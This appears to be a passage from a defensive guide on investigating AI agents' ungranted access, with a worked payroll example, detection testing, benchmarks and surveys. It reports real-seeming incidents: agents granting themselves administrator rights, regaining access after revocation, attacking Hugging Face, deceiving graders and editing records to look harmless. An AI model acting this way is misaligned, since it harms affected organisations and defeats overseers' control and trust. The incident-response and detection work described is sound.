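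Both Anthropic and its evaluation partner believed that the test machines had no internet access, and the models were told this in their prompt. A single log entry for a connection to an outside address would have shown that the belief was wrong, whatever the model was doing. The transcripts had been available since April, and finding the incidents took about a day once anyone searched for them.

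| Case | What brought it to light | Whose record | Delay | Record that might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in OpenAI's systems | Alert on unusual identity-related calls, 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | 10 days after this phase of activity began on 9 July | A daily list of administrator accounts with no grant |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Several signals correlated by a detector | Hugging Face's security monitoring | Two to five days after 11 July; nine days until the link to OpenAI | A log at OpenAI tying each outside connection to an agent's run |
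| Medicare portal | Review of past runs | OpenAI's records of its agents | At most 54 days, then at least 29 more before notice | An alert on the portal for refused requests followed by access to non-public files |
| UK AISI's test | Alert on traffic through Tor, 28 July | AISI's security monitoring | Up to three days | A live log of outside actions, compared with a written scope |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Review of past runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic's transcripts | 85 to 114 days for the April runs | A network log of test machines that should have had no outside connections |

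The entries in the last column are inferences, except for live monitoring, which AISI and Anthropic both name, and closer review of network logs, which Anthropic says could have helped.

Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in the table known to have discovered the access itself before the agents' operator did. Organisations that run agents therefore shouldn't wait for complaints, and those whose systems other people's agents can reach shouldn't count on hearing from the operator promptly. The table includes only cases that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay may be longer than it suggests. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact would not be enough on its own.

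### Pause the agent, then save the logs

None of these organisations published a general procedure for investigating a use that no grant explains. The steps below are inferred from what helped and what went wrong in their cases.

If the agent is still running and could do more harm, somebody should pause it as a precaution before the investigation starts. AISI stopped every related run within the hour. It lost only some test results, although 112 of the 122 runs turned out to contain no out-of-scope action. Pausing a sales agent might delay a few invoices. Pausing an agent that keeps a hospital's systems running would be a harder decision, and the organisation should settle in advance who makes it.

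The investigator then copies the relevant logs to a store that neither the agent nor anyone involved in the incident can change, and stops their automatic deletion. For the payroll read, the relevant logs are those of the database, the identity provider, the authorization server and the machine the agent runs on. The copies should include entries from before Monday, when the agent gained the access, because those entries probably contain the explanation.

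Cleaning up destroys evidence that no log contains. Before deleting an unauthorised account, the investigator should save its definition, group memberships and creation time. Files and running programs should be copied too. OpenAI's responders preserved the contents of an outside account that agents had used for storage, and found the Hugging Face credentials there. If they had emptied the account instead, the link between the two incidents might have gone unnoticed until somebody at Hugging Face followed up the OpenAI hostname in the company's own records.

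Log retention matters when an incident is old. An organisation that kept its logs for 90 days and was notified by Anthropic on 27 July would have had no logs from before 28 April.

### Who acted

A database log names an account. To identify the agent that used it, the investigator looks up the token's identifier in the authorization server's records to see whom the token was issued to, then checks the machine's own log for the program that opened the connection. In the payroll case, all three records point to the sales agent, acting for `user:okafor`. If they had pointed only to an account that several people use, the investigator could have attributed the use only to that account.

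Many research workloads shared one credential for OpenAI's package service. OpenAI could not have told one agent's actions from another's using only the service's log of that credential, but it could use its records of individual runs.

Identifying an agent that belongs to another organisation usually takes records from both sides. On 16 July, Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not which model was behind the agent. Four days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their findings. Both had found the same credentials and the same outside storage account, and Hugging Face's investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package service. Any one of these matches could have an innocent explanation, but it was unlikely that all three did, particularly since the companies had collected the evidence separately.

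### Look for the missing record first

Before anyone alleges a violation, the investigator should try to find the grant. It may be in a missing hour of the log, under an old identifier for the agent, or behind a token exchange that the program failed to follow. The use record may also be wrong, for instance because the database's clock had drifted. A limit on this search, perhaps two working days, would keep a case from staying open for months as a possible clerical error.

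Someone may also have approved the read in a conversation. Investigators can find out by asking the people involved an open question, such as who requested this access and when. Asking "Did you approve this?" reveals which answer would end the inquiry, so anyone who wants it to end may say yes.

If the search finds nothing, the verdict follows Zhao's rule about complete grant logs. In the payroll case, the log has had no gaps since the firm created the agent, so the read was a violation.

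### Where the permission came from

The investigator works back from the use to the earliest time the agent could have performed it. Here the daily snapshots indicate that this was on Monday. The only relevant entry in the directory's log for that day shows that an administrator put the group `sales-tools` inside `finance-readers` at 16:05. She wanted to give two sales managers access to a budget report and didn't realise that the agent was in `sales-tools`.

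The agent used a permission no one had granted it, but it did nothing to obtain that permission, so retraining or replacing the agent would not fix the problem. The same read would be a very different case if the agent had added itself to the group, or had found the administrator's password and signed in as her.

If another account created the account in question, an investigator would repeat the same steps for the creator. For each of the 22 administrator accounts at OpenAI, this would mean finding which account created it, which account created that one, and so on back to an account that a person had approved. If the trail ends at a token with no creator, the investigator can use the token issuance check to find out whether the authorization server ever issued it.

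### Revoking the credential and ending the session

Revoking a credential prevents its next use but often doesn't interrupt a session that is already open. Many databases check a password only when a program connects, so an agent that connected before the change can keep reading. A signed access token may also keep working until it expires. Ending the session doesn't prevent an agent with a working credential from immediately starting another session.

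It is safer to revoke the credential first, then end every session it opened, and then watch the logs for further activity. Tokens obtained by exchange need to be revoked separately. In the payroll case, the agent's credential is legitimate but its group membership is wrong, so the administrator should undo Monday's change. She also has to end the agent's sessions, because some systems read group memberships only at sign-in.

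OpenAI's incident in July shows that both access and running agents can remain after a first clean-up. Responders revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet within three days by another route. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to give themselves administrator rights again. Deleting accounts would not have kept them out while that key was valid. Stopping the agents also took several attempts. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every workload using this family of models was shut down, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

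When to restore access is a separate decision. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations two days after discovering the compromise of 5 July, before its incident response leaders understood what the agents' messages to one another meant. AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. A two-month pause would be excessive for a sales agent with one wrong group membership, but the comparison suggests that restoring access should depend on knowing how the agent got the permission.

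### Other uses of the same credential

The first unmatched use that anyone notices is often not the first that happened. The investigator should search every log for use of the credential by any agent, starting from the earliest time it could have been exposed. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents passed credentials to one another through the package service. A search limited to the agent in the original alert would have missed both.

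For the sales agent, the search should cover everything `finance-readers` can open and every other member of `sales-tools`. Perhaps a second agent in `sales-tools` read the payroll table on Tuesday, and reconciliation matched the read to an overly broad grant.

Searching for credentials as plain text may miss some of them. noze reports that a simple scan of Hugging Face's logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Investigators recovered four times as many after reproducing the encoding key. An organisation that can't decode the traffic has to assume that the agent took every credential it could read, and has to replace them all. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, then began a wider rotation as a precaution.

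There may be too many log entries for people to read. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and used language models to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the models tested often repeated a false line in a log as fact, which is a reason to have people check the resulting timeline against the original entries.

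### Telling whoever owns the affected system

In the payroll case, the owner is the head of finance, and telling her takes a phone call. When the system belongs to another organisation, the notice may be the only way that organisation learns what happened. Only the owner can revoke the system's credentials, search its logs and warn the people whose data it holds.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. In the Medicare case, the content of OpenAI's notice was reasonable. OpenAI described what the model had accessed, mentioned a small test file it had created, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent the notice to an address meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of the incident for another nine days.

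It seems better to send an early notice with gaps than a complete one a month later. A first notice could contain:

- the times of the access, in UTC;
- the accounts and network addresses the agent used;
- anything the agent changed or left behind;
- the logs the owner should save at once;
- the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions.

The notice should also separate what the operator knows from what it has failed to find. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence in its review that the model accessed patient-level records. That finding is based on OpenAI's records of its own agent. Determining whether the portal released such records requires the portal's logs, and the Australian government began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency.

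An organisation that investigates its own agents also has an interest in the result. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The wider period matters because a reviewer who sees only the runs the company selected can't tell whether the company missed any relevant ones.

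### The agent's own account

The quickest way to find out what an agent did may be to read its transcript, including any written reasoning, or to ask it, and this often works. OpenAI found that its models' reasoning was highly explicit about attempts to deceive the programs that graded them, and Anthropic discovered all three of its incidents by searching transcripts. An agent's description of what it did can lead an investigator to a file, an account or an outside address that would otherwise take days to find.

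The reasoning in an agent's transcript can be wrong in ways that affect the finding. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious software package and reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet it had reached was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' calendars showed the year 2026. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An investigator who accepted the transcript's conclusion would have recorded the incident as an exercise with no victims.

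The model need not be dishonest in that example, but other cases do involve dishonesty. In AISI's test, after an agent's proposed code was publicly challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

An agent questioned in a new session usually has no memory of the old one. Unless the harness supplies the transcript, the model can only produce a plausible explanation based on the question. If the investigator asks why it read the payroll table to prepare the commission report, the answer will probably mention the commission report, even if the agent read the table for another reason.

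The same caution applies to command logs recovered from places the agent controlled. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company as saying it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The logs were far more detailed than any alert, but Hugging Face still had to separate the actions that had a real effect from decoys and work out which credentials the agent had touched.

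An investigator can write down each of the agent's claims beside any outside record that confirms it. The database log would go beside "I read the payroll table once." There might be no record to confirm "I did not keep a copy," in which case that claim stays in the notes as unconfirmed.

Investigators usually spend more effort on motive than it deserves. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's belief, which the company presents as an inference, that the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test. Knowing the motive helps OpenAI decide what to change in training, but it has no bearing on whether anyone had granted the access.

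### Approval given afterwards

On Friday morning the investigator calls Moreau, the head of finance, who says the read was fine. She might mean that she approved it on Wednesday and nobody wrote it down, that she would have approved it if anyone had asked, or that she approves it now. Only an approval on Wednesday would change the finding, and only if something from that time supports it, such as a dated message. Otherwise the read was ungranted when it happened.

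The investigator should not just record her approval and close the case. If a late approval turned an ungranted use into a granted one, the person whose controls failed could remove the failure from the statistics. The next reviewer would see a payroll grant for the sales agent and conclude that somebody intended it to have access, so nobody would ask about Monday's group change. Agents and users would also learn that they can act without asking first.

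A late approval still has uses. It can allow future reads, settle whether the agent may keep the data it has, and show that the owner considers the harm small. The finding might look like this:

```
Use              sales-agent read payroll, 640 rows, Thursday 11:20 UTC
Grant at 11:20   None; grant log complete since the agent was created
Permission from  sales-tools placed in finance-readers, Monday 16:05 UTC
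Verdict          Ungranted use
Reason offered   Commission report, ticket 318, opened Wednesday
Later decision   user:moreau, Friday 09:30 UTC: may read payroll totals
Later grant      g-6077, starts Friday 09:30 UTC
```

The last two entries don't affect the verdict, and because g-6077 starts on Friday, running reconciliation again will still return Thursday's read as unmatched.

The record should also include what the approver knew. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an agent's port sweep and advised that the run could continue. Someone who later reads the incident ticket could easily mistake this advice for permission. The staff gave it after the sweep, in deciding whether to stop a test, and whoever gave it may not have known that agents had acquired administrator rights the evening before. This reading is an inference, but it is a good reason to record the question along with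 the answer.

Organisations face a similar choice when they correct public statements. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that the companies involved revised their accounts as they learned more, and argues that the failure would have been to change the claims silently. A dated correction preserves what people knew, what changed and why. For the same reason, Moreau's decision belongs in the log as a new entry dated Friday, with the finding about Thursday left unchanged.

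## Testing whether detection works

If the organisation fixes the payroll access and reconciliation then finds no ungranted use for a month, the agents may have stayed within their grants, or the detector may be broken. For example, a database upgrade might change the log's format, and a matching program that skips entries it can't read would then report no ungranted use, regardless of what the agents did. A working detector could also miss every ungranted use by chance. If it catches half of such uses, it has a one in eight chance of missing all of them in a month when there are three.

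Many organisations seem to trust their detection without checking it. Delinea (2026), a company that sells identity security products, surveyed over 2,000 IT decision-makers, and 82% were confident that they could discover the non-human identities (accounts and keys belonging to programs, including agents) with access to production systems. But fewer than one in three organisations validated the activity of these identities in real time to make sure that discovery worked.

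### Planting uses with known answers

Zhao outlines a better test, though without having run it. The tester starts with complete records of some actions, including known violations, then removes parts of the records to see whether the detector recognises that it can no longer decide. For the sales agent, the cases might include these:

| What the agent did | What the tester does to a copy of the records | Correct answer |
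|---|---|---|
| Read `payroll` with no grant | Nothing | Violation |
| Exported customers in Wales under grant g-6012 | Nothing | Covered |
| Exported customers in Wales under grant g-6012 | Deletes the filter and row count from the use record | Undecidable |
| Read `payroll` with no grant | Deletes the grant log for the period when someone could have issued a grant | Undecidable |
| Sent an email with no grant | Cuts the entry from the agent's log, signs the log again and leaves the mail gateway's log alone | Violation, if the gateway's log shows that the agent sent it |
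| Sent an email with no grant | Cuts the entry from the agent's log and removes the gateway's log | Undecidable whether every email had a grant |

When the tester deletes the grant log, the detector's correct answer is "undecidable", even though the tester knows the agent had no grant. The answer key has to be based on what the remaining records can support, because otherwise a detector could score well by guessing.

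The tester should carry out at least some of the actions for real, for example by having the agent read a table of invented salaries. Inserting rows into the `uses` table tests only the matching query. A real read also tests whether the database logs it, whether the entry reaches the log store and whether anyone looks at the result. To test detection of silent acquisition, an administrator can add a test agent to a group without a request and check whether the next snapshot comparison lists the new access.

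A staged use needs an approval, but if that approval were in the grant log, reconciliation would match the use to it and leave nothing unexplained to detect. Someone outside the detection team can instead hold the approval and the answer key, both dated before the first action, until the test ends. Responders need a way to reach that person at any hour, in case they are about to shut down a production system over a staged use. Afterwards, the organisation should note the test in its records so that a later reviewer doesn't investigate the same use again.

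Planted cases can also be too easy. If every staged read comes from an account called `test-agent`, a rule that looks for that name will catch them all. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, set five conditions for a planted fault:

- it corresponds to a documented kind of failure;
- a rule that looks only for signs of the planting can't easily find it;
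- runs with and without planted faults otherwise look alike;
- the correct answers don't depend on any detector;
- people have confirmed that the fault is real.

Neither of the benchmark's own two sets of planted faults met all five criteria. In one set, the edits that planted the faults broke a pattern that every unedited run followed, so a rule that checked only for that pattern found every fault.

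### Scoring the answers

Zhao suggests scoring correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers, false findings of a violation and the time each check takes. Here are invented results for 200 staged cases:

| Staged cases | Called violations | Called undecidable | Called covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ungranted uses with complete records | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 uses with a necessary record removed | 9 | 29 | 2 |
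| 100 granted uses with complete records | 0 | 4 | 96 |

The detector caught all 60 violations that the records could prove. It also reported nine violations that the records couldn't support and wrongly cleared two uses. Counting only the catches would hide these mistakes. A program that treated every missing grant record as a violation would also catch all 60, but it would report violations whenever a server lost an hour of its log.

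The organisation should also measure how long after each staged action someone reaches a finding. Some actions should take place at night or at a weekend, since Hugging Face's intrusion happened over a weekend. An action that nobody detects has no detection time, so an average would leave it out and make detection look faster than it is. Reporting the median time for detected actions alongside the number still undetected after, say, 30 days is clearer.

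### What 60 catches out of 60 can show

Catching all 60 staged violations doesn't show that the detector catches everything. If it misses a share *p* of such cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

If a detector catches all n ungranted uses in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 60 cases the limit is about 5%, so a detector that misses one ungranted use in twenty could still get a perfect score. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. If the detector misses one of the 60, the limit rises to 7.7%.

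The same limit applies to false accusations, so making none among 100 granted uses is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

Breaking the cases down by type makes the limits much wider. Suppose the 60 cases cover six ways of getting access, such as expired grants, found passwords and new accounts, with ten cases each. Catching all ten found-password cases is still compatible with missing 26% of such cases in general. Repeating one case 60 times adds almost nothing, because a fixed query returns the same result for identical records.

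The 3/*n* rule also requires the staged cases to be a random sample of the real ones, but nobody has a list of the real ones to sample from. The result applies only to uses like those the tester thought of. For example, an agent that reaches the payroll data through a backup copy may leave no entry in any log that the test covered. Testers can reduce this problem by taking cases from published incidents and by asking people who didn't build the detector to invent new ones, but they can't measure how much of it remains.

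### Five measures and how they can mislead

Staged tests are too much work to run every week. Between tests, an organisation can track five measures, but each can improve while detection stays the same or gets worse.

| Measure | How it can improve without better detection | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of privileged actions that have an independent record | Leave out routes that have no log; define fewer actions as privileged | Share of staged actions that left a record, by route |
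| Share of recorded uses that match a grant | Issue broader or longer grants | How long grants last, and how much of their scope agents use |
| Share of recorded uses that are undecidable | Count them as covered; lose the use records too | Hours missing from each log |
| Age of the oldest unexplained use | Close old cases without an explanation; delete old logs | Number of cases closed, with the reason for each |
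| Detection delay, from the use to the finding | Start counting at the alert; stop searching old records | Share of staged uses that nobody found |

The share of actions with an independent record is the hardest to calculate, because actions that left no record anywhere are also missing from the total. Testers can estimate it by staging a known number of actions and counting how many were independently recorded. Nian and colleagues add that a log can have high coverage but little detail. For example, it may show every database call but omit the queries. They therefore separately measure how many of the required fields each entry contains.

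The share of uses matched to a grant is the easiest measure to improve artificially. In the invented month of 10,000 actions, 9,850 uses (98.5%) matched a grant. If managers had made each agent's grants wide enough to cover the 20 uses with the wrong arguments, the share would have been 98.7%. Longer grants covering the 40 late uses would have raised it to 99.1%. The agents would have done the same things, but the organisation would have detected 60 fewer violations.

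Even if a policy lists exactly the permissions a task needs, an agent may hold some of them before it first needs them and keep others after their last use. An organisation can't catch this by checking only which permissions the task needs. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of access that agents keep after they have finished using it, separately considers what a grant covers, when it starts and when it ends.

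Reports should never list undecidable uses under the same heading as covered ones. *Operational Identity* (2026) makes this point about audits of how systems decide whether two records refer to the same thing, where combining "indeterminate" with "pass" would make a system that nobody can examine look compliant.

Average detection delay can also rise when detection improves, because a team starts finding older cases. Anthropic's review of old evaluation runs found incidents that were about three months old, and a company that skipped such a review would have reported a shorter average delay. Finding old cases should count in a team's favour, so it helps to report their delay separately from the delay on recent uses.

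### Reading a benchmark score

Published benchmarks can supply more cases than one organisation could stage, but a single score can conceal what they measure. Part of CatchBench tests programs that read an agent's declared configuration and flag any capability its task doesn't need. It contains 1,187 configurations from six sources. Its measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of excess capabilities that the program flags):

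```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

A combined set of five rules that cite OWASP guidance had an F1 score of 0.654, not much higher than the 0.601 scored by a program that flags every capability in every configuration. Flagging everything finds all the excess capabilities, so that program's recall is 1, and its F1 implies that about 43% of its flags were correct. The rules had a recall of 0.910, so they missed 9% of the excess capabilities, and their F1 implies that about 51% of their flags were correct.

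Zhao breaks the scores down by source:

| Source of the configurations | How the benchmark decided what was excess | F1 for flagging everything | F1 for the combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents | Two language models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n workflows | Two language models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP servers | Two language models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 |
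| InjecAgent | Labels from the benchmark's lists of user and attacker tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent | The agent didn't use the tool in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Artificial configurations | The researchers added the excess | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources | All of these methods | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The rules did slightly worse than flagging everything on the MCP servers and SWE-agent. Their best result, on InjecAgent, is suspect because every configuration from that source lists the tool the user needs first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest, without reading names or permissions, found all 510 excess capabilities and raised no false alarms. A perfect score on InjecAgent therefore doesn't show that a program would be useful in an office.

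The labels have other weaknesses. An agent may leave a tool unused in one run and need it in the next, so the tools that SWE-agent didn't use weren't necessarily excessive. Language models supplied some of the labels, and Zhao and colleagues warn that testing one of those models as an auditor would mean grading it against its own answers. So they tested a third model that hadn't done any of the labelling. On the 1,182 configurations that both judged, it scored 0.695 and the rules scored 0.648. But its score was 0.990 on InjecAgent and only 0.362 to 0.744 on the three sources that other models had labelled.

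Even a perfect score on this CatchBench test would not show that a program can detect ungranted use, because the test includes no record of what an agent did, and its labels cover what the agent needed, not what anyone had approved. CatchBench also tests programs on records of actual runs, but there the programs have to predict whether the agent failed at its task or find the step where it went wrong.

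### Benchmarks closer to ungranted use

As of late 2026, no public benchmark seems to supply both a use log and a grant log and score how well a detector finds the uses no grant covers. Several benchmarks cover part of the problem.

*ScopeJudge* (2026) comes closest to testing this kind of detection. It scores monitors against expert labels that mark every tool call by agents doing offensive security work as in or out of scope. The recorded runs contain 6 to 170 tool calls each and come from five model families, which makes it harder for a monitor to succeed by learning one model's behaviour. However, the scope is given as an objective, constraints and a general policy in ordinary language, so a monitor has to interpret instructions instead of looking up a grant with a recipient and an expiry time.

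Another approach is to infer the permissions from the user's request. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses a model to extract a plan from the prompt, then compares the agent's logged calls with the plan. The paper tested this method on AgentDojo runs by a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, including 629 attacked runs, and the attack compromised the agent in 300 of those. The inferred plan shows what the task seemed to require, which may differ from what someone with authority approved.

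*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a detector on recorded workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. The labels mark whether the agent behaved safely, so they can't be used to tell whether its actions were covered by a grant. An agent could act unsafely with a grant, for example by making an approved payment to a fraudster, or safely without one, for example by reading a harmless table.

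*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark with something like a grant log. Each office task has a set of authorized changes, and the benchmark checks every change the agent makes against that set. For each failure, it reports the change, the object and the rule broken. It scores agents on whether they stay within their authority, but doesn't score detectors. Somebody could probably adapt it to do so by giving a detector the authorized set as a grant log, adding expiry times and approvers, and deleting some records as Zhao suggests.

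### What organisations report about themselves

Without such a benchmark, most figures on how well organisations detect ungranted access come from surveys. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports that agents access unapproved data at 41% of organisations. The online survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT and security and half in development and engineering.

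The 41% may measure excess permission rather than use, because the chart beside it compares the data that agents are allowed to access with the data they "can access in practice". Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* nevertheless says that agents touched roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved.

Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents access, because visibility is so poor. In the survey, 71% of respondents reported gaps in their view of which agents use credentials, as did half of those who called their company's approach to agents "highly secure". Asked which credential problems their companies had experienced with non-human identities, 35% selected difficulty in tracking or auditing how credentials are used. These answers are easier to trust than the 41%, because people are more likely to know that they lack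 a log than to know what it would have contained.

In September, Delinea (2026) reported a much higher figure, with 87% of IT leaders saying that an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Delinea surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, at organisations that used AI and had at least 500 staff. According to Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026), the 87% covers incidents that respondents had "experienced or suspected", in which the access went beyond what the task required, so someone may have granted some of that access.

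In Delinea's survey, only 19% of IT and security leaders said their organisation could detect the most recent out-of-scope access in real time, while 55% of organisations took a full day or longer. These detection times exclude access that nobody detected. Only 36% of IT leaders could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorized it. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* adds that some employees who saw an AI tool access more than they expected never reported it.

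Both companies sell products that address the problems their surveys describe, which gives them a reason to choose questions that produce alarming answers. SiliconANGLE's *1Password aims to cut standing access risks for AI agents* (2026) reports that 1Password published its results on 28 July, the same day it launched a product that gives agents temporary access to infrastructure. But self-reporting can also make the figures too low, since an organisation with no detection may honestly answer that it has had no incidents. The companies asked different groups of people different questions, so the difference between 41% and 87% doesn't show that the problem doubled over the summer.

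A more useful survey would ask how many ungranted uses each organisation had staged in the past year, how many of those it had caught and how long it took to catch them. Respondents could answer from their test records, and an organisation that had never run a test would have to report that it had staged none.
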